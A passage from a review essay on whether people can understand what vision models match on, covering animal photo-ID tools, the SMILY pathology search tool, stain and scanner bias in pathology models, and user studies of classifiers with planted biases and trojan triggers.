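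All three giraffe experts found PAIR-X more useful than a standard heatmap, but they were split between PAIR-X and the older kind of point matching. One, a longtime HotSpotter user, preferred its pictures, although the software could no longer handle the database. Another thought those pictures had too many lines. These are preferences, and the heatmaps in Plummer and colleagues' study were popular too. It would take a test with known answers to find out whether the experts accept fewer wrong matches with PAIR-X, or can predict what the model will match.

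### Rankings built from matching points

A program can compute a similarity score from the matching points themselves, instead of explaining the score afterwards. *Near-perfect photo-ID of the Hula painted frog* (Yesharim, Perl and colleagues, 2026) does this for a critically endangered frog with individual patterns of white spots on its belly. One network finds distinctive points, another matches them between two photographs, and the score is the number of matches. Neither network was trained on animal identification.

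With point matching, the highest-ranked photograph showed the right frog 97.8% of the time. A deep model that compares whole-image embeddings reached 60.2% after the researchers trained it on these frogs. The 60.2% comes from a small validation set with 11 frogs photographed on more than one date, but point matching got every frog right on the same set. The comparison may favour point matching because a researcher assigned the frogs' identities with the help of Wild-ID, an older point-matching program, before confirming them by eye. Any recaptures that Wild-ID missed would count as different frogs.

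A user can see the lines that the program counted, but it is harder to know how many are enough. In the researchers' examples, two photographs of the same frog had 666 matches, and photographs of two different frogs had 189. A picture with 189 lines could easily convince someone who has never seen a true match. The researchers therefore calculated thresholds. Requiring 384 matches kept 95% of the true pairs, but 22% of the accepted pairs were wrong. Requiring 479 lowered that error rate to 5% but kept only 85% of the true pairs.

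Kargin, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *WildMatch*, take the confidence of each match into account as well:

s(x, x′) = (1 / min(n, n′)) Σ P_ij

P_ij is the matcher's confidence that point i in one photograph corresponds to point j in the other, and n and n′ are the numbers of points in the two photographs. The sum covers the pairs that pass a confidence threshold and in which each point is the other's highest-confidence match. With 400 points in one photograph, 500 in the other and 100 matches at an average confidence of 0.8, the score is (100 × 0.8) / 400 = 0.2.

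WildMatch adapts an existing matcher to a species using only labels that identify the individual animal in each photograph. Training raises the scores of pairs that show the same animal and lowers the scores of similar-looking pairs that show different animals. On 44 lynxes that had not appeared in training, the share of correct first choices, averaged so that each lynx counts equally, rose from 26.7% to 31.8%. The researchers first remove the background, because a fixed camera photographs the same scenery behind every animal. If the animal's outline is accurate, this prevents the matcher from wrongly matching photographs by their scenery.

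Kargin and colleagues argue that an expert can inspect every result because the ranking consists of these correspondences. This is an advantage over PAIR-X, but their pictures show only the 10 most confident of 350 to 420 matches, about 3%, and a wrong animal might also have ten good ones. To save time, both systems also normally use whole-image embeddings to choose a shortlist first, 250 photographs by default in WildMatch and 100 for the frogs. If the right animal isn't on the shortlist, the lines can't show why. Like a heatmap, the lines also show where the images match but not which visual properties match there.

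Yesharim and colleagues built a web application in which experts confirm or reject proposed frog matches. Neither paper measures how well people do this.

### Matching patches and people's decisions

A larger study with people, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), used photographs of everyday objects and birds. It introduced two classifiers that base their answers on matching patches. Both first choose the 50 training images most similar to the new photograph as a whole. They then reorder these by comparing patches and take the most common class among the top 20.

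The two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, differ in how they pair the patches. EMD-Corr treats each image as a set of weighted patches and finds the way to turn one set into the other that moves the least weight over the shortest distance overall. CHM-Corr uses a separate network to find corresponding locations, then measures how similar they are. Both divide each image into 49 patches, which gives 2,401 possible pairs, but base each comparison on only five pairs. A user can therefore see every pair that determined an image's place in the new order, whereas WildMatch's pictures show only a small sample of the lines.

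In one example, a classifier that compares whole images labelled an ibex "parachute" because its nearest neighbours also showed clouds in a blue sky. CHM-Corr matched mainly parts of the animal and labelled it correctly. It was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs with a sticker designed to make networks output "toaster" (59.9% against 55.0%), but slightly less accurate on normal ImageNet photographs (74.4% against 76.1%).

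The researchers also tested a classifier that compared the parts bird guides recommend (beak, neck, right wing, right foot and tail) when they were visible. It identified 81.5% of birds, while CHM-Corr, which selects its own patches, identified 83.3%. The difference is small, but CHM-Corr seems to use some information from outside the parts a birdwatcher would check first. Hidden body parts could also explain some of the difference, since they left the guidebook classifier with fewer patches to compare.

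In the user study, 354 people judged ImageNet photographs and 355 judged bird photographs. They saw a photograph, the classifier's answer, its confidence and usually an explanation, then decided whether the answer was right. The researchers sampled equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Some participants saw the nearest neighbours, which were whole training images from the predicted class. Others saw images with the five matching patches marked, or the same images without the marks, which separates the effect of the marks from that of the images.

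The explanations with matching patches were more useful to participants than ordinary nearest neighbours, and helped them reject wrong answers more accurately than any other explanation tested. On both collections, people and classifiers working together could be more accurate than either alone. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which example images improved people's own classifications more than heatmaps did.

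These results show whether people can tell if a label is right, but an auditor needs to know what the model matches on. A participant who can see that the animal is an ibex can reject "parachute" without knowing that the sky caused the error. Nearest neighbours may help simply by reminding people what the class looks like, whatever the model used. To test whether the marked patches teach people what the model matches on, researchers could replace the sky in the ibex photograph and ask participants to predict the classifier's new label.

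## Image search for pathologists: tools for testing what counts as similar

Some search tools let users change a query without an image editor and see how the results change. SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), a 2019 tool built by Google researchers, is one such tool for pathologists, who examine thin, stained slices of tissue, often to diagnose cancer. Its network is old by now, but its users ran small experiments on the model, which the other studies rarely allowed.

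### What SMILY treats as similar

*Similar Image Search for Histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) describes a search tool called SMILY. A network turns a patch of tissue, 300 by 300 pixels, into an embedding of 128 numbers, and SMILY finds the stored patches whose embeddings are closest in straight-line distance. It tries eight rotations and mirror images of each patch because tissue has no right way up.

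The network learned from about 500 million everyday photographs in 18,000 classes, such as dogs and trees. In each training step it was given two images from one class and one from another, and learned to place the two from the same class closer together. It can place two patches of tissue close together because they come from the same organ, show the same cancer, have a similar stain or contain the same structure, such as a nerve.

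Hegde and colleagues tested several of these properties separately. For 63.9% of prostate patches, at least one of the first five results showed the same structure, compared with 45.2% for an older method. With patches from the breast, colon and prostate, the figure was 65.3% for structure alone but 40.0% for structure and organ together, so many results showed the right structure in the wrong organ.

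The score for prostate cancer grade is harder to interpret. Pathologists grade this cancer by its Gleason pattern, which describes how the glands are arranged. At least one of SMILY's five results had the right pattern for 76.0% of queries. But the database contained equal numbers of patches from four categories, so five independent random picks would include a right one 1 − (3/4)⁵ = 76% of the time. This comparison may be unfair to SMILY, since nearest neighbours tend to be less varied than random patches. The researchers may also have computed the score differently, because they report 28.3% for random search on nine structures, where the same calculation gives 45%.

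Better evidence comes from a blind study in which pathologists rated results without knowing whether SMILY or a random draw had produced them. SMILY's results averaged 61.0 and random results 30.0 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combined cancer grade and structure. The pathologists could confidently identify the organ in only 32.0% of individual results, so even experts often can't tell by eye whether two patches come from the same organ.

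### Three ways to change a search

Cai, Reif and colleagues designed SMILY's controls with three pathologists (*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, 2019). They met for an hour about every other week for several months, first using paper cut-outs and later working software. The pathologists wanted to decide which kind of similarity counted for the case in front of them. Sometimes they wanted to match a single gland, and sometimes a pattern across the whole image, which they described with words like "silky". Inflammation might matter at one moment but distract them the next.

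The researchers built three tools, each of which replaces the query embedding q with a new one, q′, and leaves the network unchanged.

- *Refine by region*: the user crops the image, and q′ is the embedding of the crop. SMILY then searches only among stored crops of a similar size.
- *Refine by example*: the user marks n good results with embeddings e, and q′ = (1/n) Σ e. The original query no longer counts.
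- *Refine by concept*: the user moves a slider for a concept such as "fused glands", and q′ = q + tV, where t is the slider's position and V is the concept vector.

The researchers found each concept's direction vector by training a simple classifier on 100 images labelled by two pathologists. Vectors learned from 20 labels were already close to those learned from the full set, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Early users expected the opposite end of the "fused glands" slider to show separate glands, but it sometimes showed no glands. The researchers therefore retrained such vectors using images of the opposing concept as negative examples.

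Pathologists who didn't know which results came from a refined search rated how strongly the desired concept appeared, on a seven-point scale.

| Tool | Before refinement | After refinement | Cases in which the concept became stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Example | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Concept | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

Another pathologist then looked at the images for each slider, without seeing its name, and tried to say what it controlled. This pathologist identified most concepts correctly, but listed three additional concepts for the "fused glands" slider, two of them biologically related to gland fusion. A slider can therefore change other features along with the one it is named for. At its maximum, the "fused glands" slider sometimes returned harmless connective tissue whose small dots resembled extremely fused glands.

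### Twelve pathologists and six difficult images

The main study involved 12 pathologists who averaged 9.8 years of experience after training. Each analysed six prostate images on which other pathologists had disagreed, three with SMILY and three with a conventional interface that only listed the most similar images in order. The averages below are on seven-point scales.

| Measure | SMILY | Conventional interface |
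|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Help with thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Trust: the system is capable | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Trust: the system is benevolent | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Would continue to use it | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, and all 12 participants preferred SMILY. They also clicked through fewer additional pages of results with SMILY, an average of 0.4 compared with 2.6 with the conventional interface.

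Diagnostic accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the interfaces. With 36 diagnoses per interface, the study could have detected only a large difference, and Cai and colleagues say that finding a subtle one would require a clinical trial. So the pathologists trusted SMILY more, but there is no evidence that they diagnosed better with it or understood it correctly.

### Experiments on the algorithm

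Some pathologists began to use the tools in a way the designers had not planned. When a result surprised them, they looked for a feature of the query image that could explain it. One guessed that the algorithm was responding to single nuclei, and another that a large benign gland at the edge had taken up too much of the image. They could test a guess like the second by cropping out the gland and searching again.

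Participants also used the tools to decide whether a mistake was theirs or the algorithm's. One kept getting images of PIN, abnormal prostate tissue that isn't yet cancer, and began to doubt their own reading of the case. This doubt was useful if the search was matching on something relevant, but otherwise it wasted the pathologist's time. Participants removed whatever they thought was misleading the search and then searched again. Over time, some began cropping out such areas in advance.

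Cai and colleagues report this behaviour through quotations and examples. They don't say how many of the 12 pathologists tested the algorithm, how often, or whether their theories were right. Nobody could have checked the theories, because the researchers had no independent record of what drove each match. Cai and colleagues warn that confirmation bias may lead users to refine a search until it supports what they already believe. One participant had the same worry about the sliders, wondering how much of the result reflected their own interpretation.

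### Steering and auditing

Even a slider that works perfectly for *steering* a search towards the results a user wants may not help them *audit* the search, which means finding out why it returned the results it did before any steering.

Suppose a model describes each patch by two numbers, one for how fused the glands are and one for how purple the stain is. The query is (1, 3), and the database contains three patches. Moving the "fused glands" slider up by 2 changes the query to (3, 3).

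| Patch | Embedding | Distance from the original query | Distance after moving the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: separate glands, purple | (0, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| B: fused glands, purple | (3, 3) | 2 | 0 |
| C: same glands as the query, pale | (1, 0) | 3 | 3.6 |

The slider works, since the patch with fused glands moves to the top. But patch C, whose glands match the original query exactly, comes last both times because of its stain. A pathologist who sees the results follow the slider could easily conclude that the search compares glands. A better test is to stain the same tissue more palely and search again. The query becomes (1, 0) and patch C moves from last to first, which clearly shows that the model relies on the stain.

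Refining by example is no better for an audit, because it discards the query whose results the user wanted to explain. Cropping comes closest, since it removes part of the image, much as the squares in Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion task did. If cropping out the gland makes the strange results disappear, something about the gland probably mattered. But SMILY compares the crop with a different set of stored images, and that alone could change the results. Cropping also can't remove a stain, because the stain covers the whole slide.

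### Embeddings that carry the medical centre

Stains matter because laboratories prepare tissue differently and scan it on different machines, so an image's appearance can indicate which medical centre it came from. Hegde and colleagues argued that SMILY's network was not overfit to any laboratory or scanner, because it had never trained on pathology images. That is a good reason to think it had not learned the look of particular centres. But a network trained on everyday photographs can still respond to colour, and their tests did not check whether the stain affected its matches.

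Newer models train on large collections of pathology slides. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 patches, covering five cancer types from five centres. For each patch they looked at the 50 nearest neighbours and computed a *robustness index*:

R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre)

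Virchow2 was the only model with an index above 1, scoring 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings predicted which centre a patch came from with 99.3% accuracy, but predicted the cancer type with only 83% accuracy.

To test whether the centre affects a search, rather than just being predictable, De Jong and colleagues also assigned each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours and examined the neighbours that led to wrong answers. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. An image search would show these at the top of its results.

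A neighbour with the same cancer type and the same centre raises both counts in this index, so it says little about which property matters. PathoROB, a later benchmark that covers 34 centres according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), counts only the informative neighbours:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours that share the query's class but come from another centre, and OS is the number that come from the query's centre but have another class. Suppose that, of 50 neighbours, 20 share both properties with the query, 10 share only the class, 15 share only the centre and 5 share neither. The first index is 30/35 = 0.86, and the second is 10/25 = 0.40.

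*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) comes closer to the test with the paler stain, using tissue prepared with 13 stains and scanned on seven machines. Given a patch from one scanner, a model had to find the same patch from another scanner among 256 candidates. Seven models ranked the right patch first 75% to 98% of the time, but only 56% to 83% of the time when the stain changed instead of the scanner. Part of this drop has a biological cause, because the differently stained patches came from neighbouring slices and did not contain exactly the same cells. The scanner comparison used the same slice, so those failures result from the scanning.

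Extra training on matched patches raised these figures to over 99% across scanners and to 88–93% across stains, for scanners and stains not used in that training. The PathoROB index also rose for all seven models, from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The PathoROB gain is probably slightly overstated, since the researchers used the index to choose when to stop training. The best current models therefore depend less on the centre, but the dependence hasn't disappeared.

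### Whether the refinement tools could reveal the centre

A pathologist can see some of the differences between hospitals' images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows the same kind of tissue from two Dutch hospitals, and one hospital's images are markedly more purple. If a purple query returned a page of purple images, a user might be suspicious, but could also take them for good matches. Other differences, such as those between scanners, may be much harder to see.

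One of SMILY's concepts was tissue overstained with eosin, a pink dye. Moving that slider would bring up pinker or paler patches whether or not the stain had influenced the original search. Refining by example could help a user move away from the purple results, but only if at least one useful result from another centre was already on the page.

Printing the centre and scanner next to each result would be more informative. If 12 of 15 results came from a centre that supplied a fifth of the database, a user would have reason to look further, though that centre might treat more patients with this cancer. SMILY already let users restrict results to chosen diagnoses, and a similar filter could exclude the query's own centre. If good matches appeared only then, images from that centre had probably been displacing them. The cleanest check is to scan the same slide on a second machine and see whether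 the search returns the same cases.

More recent search tools show users more of what a match is based on. The tool in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) displays the patches that produced the match, so the user can check whether the tissue is comparable, though comparable patches may still have matched because of their stain. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) describes a search that compares images using only five sparse features and keeps 97.7% of the quality of the full embeddings. A user could read through five features, but a language model, not a pathologist, judged whether those features had clear meanings.

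Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, look directly for features that reflect the scanner. They trained a classifier to tell from sparse features which of two acquisition setups had produced an image of prostate tissue. The training images showed the same tissue under both setups, so the classifier could not rely on differences between patients. They then set the features with the largest weights to zero, which improved predictions of relapse on images from other setups. In a search tool, a switch for these features would be closer to an audit than a concept slider, because users could turn off a suspected cause and see which of the original results disappeared.

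A pathologist would still have to suspect the scanner before using such a switch. Cai and colleagues' participants looked for explanations in glands and nuclei, as they were trained to do. Researchers could test how often pathologists suspect the stain or scanner by building a search engine that deliberately matches on one of them and counting how many users work this out.

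## Classifiers with planted biases: whether users can find the feature

To score people's theories about a model, experimenters need to know the right answer, which the SMILY study could not provide. One solution is to plant a bias by altering the training data so that a chosen property predicts the label. The experimenters then train a classifier on the data and ask people what it relies on.

Planting a property in the data isn't enough, because the model may ignore it, as Goyal and colleagues' network ignored colour. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore checked each model with a *spurious score*:

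SC(c, j) = P[f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j]

Here c is the planted feature, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, and j is the class it accompanied in training. Among images that the model f does not already assign to j, the score is the share that f assigns to j once the feature is added. If adding the tag moves 180 of 200 such X-rays to j, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every planted feature and class.

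### Two animals made of blocks

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, ran a controlled experiment with planted biases. They wrote Two4Two, a program that draws two imaginary animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved in towards the middle of its body, and a Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards. The position of these legs is a number from 0 to 1, with low values for Peeky and high values for Stretchy. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the animal is equally likely to be either, so a classifier can improve its accuracy by also using other features.

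The program also controls the animal's colour and the background colour (both from red to blue), the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres) and the animal's posture. Sixt and colleagues planted two biases and left background and posture unrelated to the class.

- *Colour*: where the leg positions overlap, Stretchies tended to be red and Peekies blue. Away from the overlap, colour gradually became random. Colour therefore helps exactly where the legs don't, but most pictures show no clear pattern.
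- *Shape*: clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones. In between, shape was random, so it told the classifier nothing that the legs didn't.

The trained classifier was right 96.7% of the time. To find out what it relied on, the researchers changed one property at a time and recorded the classifier's *logit*, the number whose sign decides the class. In the table, R² measures how well a straight line predicts the change in the logit from the change in the property. It is near 1 if changing the property moves the logit steadily in one direction, and near 0 if the logit moves in no consistent direction.

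| Property changed | Predictions that flipped | Median change in output | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Posture: rotation | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Posture: bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |

Sixt and colleagues counted the legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. Posture is a debatable case, because rotating the animal typically changed the output more than changing the shape of its blocks did. The researchers counted rotation as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction, but R² would also be near 0 if turning the animal either way had the same effect. A participant who calls posture relevant is therefore wrong by the study's standard but may be right about the model.

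### Three displays of the same classifier

In the main study, 240 people recruited online, all with academic degrees, watched three short tutorial videos and passed comprehension tests. Each person then saw one of three displays, which all contained the same number of images.

- *Sorted images*, the baseline: 50 pictures in five columns, ordered by the classifier's output from "very certain" of one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" of the other.
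- *Counterfactual images*: rows in which one picture gradually changes so that the classifier's output moves from one animal towards the other.
- *Concepts*: rows of example pictures with highlighted regions, one set for each of five patterns that a program had found in the classifier's activations.

To make the counterfactual images, Sixt and colleagues used an invertible network, which can turn its embeddings back into pictures. It converts a picture x into an embedding z = φ(x) and computes the output as

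f(x) = w · z + b

A counterfactual image is then

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

where α is the size of the step and φ⁻¹ runs the network backwards. The step changes the output by α(w · w). For example, if w is (3, 4), then w · w is 25, so a step of α = 0.2 raises the output by 5 and moves the embedding by (0.6, 0.8). The classifier itself produces the new picture, so the method avoids Goyal and colleagues' worry that a separate image generator may have learned correlations of its own.

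Participants rated each of the five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier and gave a written reason. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Right answer | Sorted images | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
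| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactual images were not significantly better overall than the simple sorted grid. They were significantly better for legs and colour but significantly worse for background.

Even the small overall lead may be overstated. Two annotators read the written reasons and excluded people who had copied and pasted answers or badly misunderstood the instructions. Of the 80 people in each group, they excluded 9 who saw sorted images, 18 who saw counterfactual images and 21 who saw concepts. If confusing displays led people to write confused reasons, the filter removed more of the people whom the counterfactual images and concepts had failed to help.

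### Why counterfactual images revealed the colour bias

The counterfactual images in a row all start from the same animal, so a viewer can see which properties change with the classifier's output. Sixt and colleagues trained a separate network to measure these changes. From one end of a row to the other, the legs' position changed by 0.66, shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and background by only 0.045.

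In the sorted grid, neighbouring pictures differ in every property at once, and the colour pattern holds only for ambiguous animals. Many participants expected any property that mattered to fit every image. One argued that colour couldn't matter because both Peekies and Stretchies came in blue. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others accepted that colour could matter without deciding every case.

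The sorted grid worked very well for shape, even though the classifier relied on shape less than on colour. Clear Peekies were mostly cubic and clear Stretchies mostly round, so the pattern was easy to see. But this pattern was in the data, so the grid would have looked much the same if the classifier had ignored shape. The 93% result therefore shows that people noticed the correlation between shape and class, but not that they could tell whether the classifier relied on shape.

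Counterfactual images created a different problem, because the background also changed very slightly. Of the participants who saw them, 29 wrote that the background didn't change. Another 21 noticed a change. Of these, 12 concluded that the background was relevant, and 9 thought the change was too small to matter. Viewers can't tell from the pictures how large a change has to be to matter. Printing the measured changes next to each row might help.

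### Why people could not read the concepts

People who saw concepts did worse than guessing on every property. Their errors were also systematic. About 81% called the background relevant, but only 46% called the legs relevant, even though the legs mattered far more than anything else.

Part of the problem was that colour, shape and posture overlap on the animal, so a highlighted animal could mean any of the three, as one participant pointed out. Another expected that if the legs mattered, the program would mark only the legs and the adjoining part of the spine, but it always marked at least the whole animal. Across the study, 38 participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently.

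The concepts also correlated only weakly with the classifier's output (between 0.21 and 0.34). The researchers didn't label them as evidence for Peeky or Stretchy because many would have had examples of both animals under one label. They had designed the dataset to challenge explanations that highlight regions, and had predicted this result. It is strong evidence against displaying these concepts this way, but concepts that correlate more strongly with the output might do better.

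### When nobody says what to look for

Sixt and colleagues' questionnaire named all five properties, so participants had to consider the shape of the blocks even if they had never thought about it, whereas an auditor usually has no such list.

Adebayo and colleagues tested how much it matters to know in advance which feature to suspect. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. They compared heatmaps from biased and normal models with an ideal heatmap that marked only the planted feature, using SSIM, a similarity measure that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

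For the tag on hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the biased model, so the heatmaps marked the tag. But they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for a normal model that didn't rely on it. The difference almost disappeared for dog photographs, where scores were 0.71 to 0.88 for the biased model and 0.73 to 0.81 for the normal one. A user who suspected the tag and saw it highlighted could conclude that either model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

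Heatmaps can't highlight a tag on images that have none, so a user who doesn't suspect the tag may never see it highlighted. TCAV, which scores concepts that the user chooses, has a similar limit, because someone must first think of the tag and collect examples of it. When Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to compare only ordinary medical concepts, such as regions of the hand, they could not tell the biased model from the normal one.

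They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants in half of the conditions received a warning about possible spurious features. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Biased model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, warning |
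|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the biased model. Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV lowered the median rating by one point to 3, the middle of the scale. These participants may have noticed that something was wrong, but the rating doesn't show that they had identified the feature.

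Ratings of whether a model is fit for deployment also depend on both whether users found the feature and whether they think it matters. In Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown spurious features, and argues that some explanations may. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

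### Picking a planted trigger from a list

Some planted features appear in no image that an auditor would normally see. A *trojan* is a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular answer whenever a trigger appears. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using triggers that most people would recognise:

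- Four were small pasted pictures. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in an image made the network answer "bullfrog". These worked 92% to 98% of the time.
- Four were styles. An image redrawn with the texture of elephant skin, for example, became "ice cream". These worked 82% to 100% of the time.
- Four were ordinary objects that were already in the photographs. A fork, for example, made the network answer "cicada". These worked only 31% to 43% of the time.

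The network's accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would show little sign of the planted biases. Casper and colleagues gave 16 heatmap methods an unrealistic advantage by applying them to images that already contained a pasted trigger. Most were still little or no better at marking the trigger than a simple program that outlines edges.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods, two of them new, for finding images or patches that produce the trojan's answer. The methods were not given examples of the trigger. People looked at the results and tried to pick the trigger from a list of candidates. The best of the earlier methods adjusts an image generator to make patches that cause the network to misclassify many different photographs. They found these tools more useful than heatmaps but still saw much room for improvement.

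Choosing a feature from a list is much easier than discovering it without one. If a synthesised image shows an orange and white blur, "clownfish" is the obvious choice from a list that also includes a fork, a green star and some jellybeans. Without the list, the same blur could be a traffic cone, a tabby cat or a life jacket.

Picking the trigger from a list is easier than naming it unaided because the list has fewer alternatives. Suppose 2% of all objects would fit a blurry image about as well as the true trigger. A list with nine wrong options would contain 0.18 such objects on average, so a person would usually choose correctly. Someone naming the trigger from the same image without a list might have to consider 5,000 everyday objects, 100 of which would fit about equally well. A high score on the list therefore shows that the image carries some information about the trigger, but not that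 a person could have named it.

Users may name the trigger correctly without knowing why a synthesised image fools the network. Casper and colleagues warn that such an image could influence the network through hidden patterns instead of the object people see in it. One of their new methods, SNAFUE, therefore searches for natural pictures that fool the network when pasted into another photograph. An auditor can repeat this test with several pictures of the same kind of object, such as different forks, which makes it less likely that a peculiarity of one picture is responsible.

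### Learning to predict a biased classifier

People can also show that they have understood a bias by predicting the classifier's answers, without having to choose the bias from a list or describe it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), by Colin, Fel and colleagues, tested whether heatmaps help people learn to make these predictions. The study recruited 1,150 people online, and about 240 participants in each of its three experiments passed the checks.

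Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, usually with heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. Hiding the heatmaps during the test mattered because a heatmap can give away the answer. To measure how much the explanations had helped, the researchers computed

Utility-K = P(ψ_K(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ_0(x) = f(x))

The numerator is the share of correct predictions by people who studied K images with explanations, and the denominator is the share by people who studied the same images without them. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

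In one experiment, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by backgrounds such as snow or grass. Half of its answers were wrong, so a participant who predicted the correct animal every time would score 50%. The other experiments used leaves from two families that are hard to tell apart by shape, and photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which an ordinary ImageNet classifier often confused. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last of the three tests. The uninformative heatmaps marked eye-catching regions without using the classifier.

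| Heatmaps during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Uninformative | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Saliency | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |

Heatmaps were most useful for the planted background bias, where Grad-CAM had a utility of 1.34 over the three tests. For leaves, they mainly helped people learn faster. After five examples, people with Saliency heatmaps scored 83.2%, compared with 70.1% for people without heatmaps. By the last test, the gap was less than four points. For foxes, none of the six methods tested helped significantly.

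Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where to look but not what to look for. Snow and a husky are in different places, so a heatmap on the snow nearly identifies the feature the classifier uses. A heatmap on a fox's ears doesn't show whether their length, colour or outline matters. In support of this explanation, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. That correlation rests on only three pairs of classes, though, and the fox classifier's mistakes may have been hard to predict for other reasons. The results with Two4Two's concepts independently support the same explanation, because people also struggled to separate properties that shared a location there.

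Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help users. Some methods that scored best on faithfulness were among the least useful on the husky and leaf tasks. A heatmap can be accurate but too complicated for a person to learn from.

### Heatmaps for a word

With some newer heatmaps, the user types a word and the program marks the regions that match it, which seems to show what the model matches on as well as where. An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on snow could type "snow" and see whether any region is marked. But *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) shows that these heatmaps often mark regions for things that aren't in the picture. For example, the word "cat" can highlight a dog.

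This happens because models such as CLIP give related words similar embeddings. Let θ be the angle between the embeddings of "dog" and "cat". If the heatmap V depends linearly on the embedding of the word, then

V_cat = cos θ · V_dog + V_rest

where V_rest comes from the part of "cat" that is at right angles to "dog". Bilgiç and colleagues compared the embeddings of all 1,000 ImageNet class names and found an average cosine of 0.59. With that value, the heatmap for "cat" contains 59% of the heatmap for "dog", even if there is no cat.

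The correction removes what a word's embedding shares with a set of related words before making the heatmap. In a study, 200 participants looked at heatmaps and said which class the model was focusing on. They were right more often and felt more confident with the corrected heatmaps. They trusted the explanations more after seeing the correct answer.

The correct answer in this study was the word used to produce the heatmap, so the study tested whether people could read the heatmap, not whether they could find a bias. The correction may also hide information an auditor needs, because CLIP compares the image with the full embedding of "cat", including the part it shares with "dog". If a dog raises the score for "cat", the misleading heatmap was showing a real property of the model. The corrected heatmap isolates what is specific to "cat", but it doesn't show how the model scores the original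 word.

### Written bias reports

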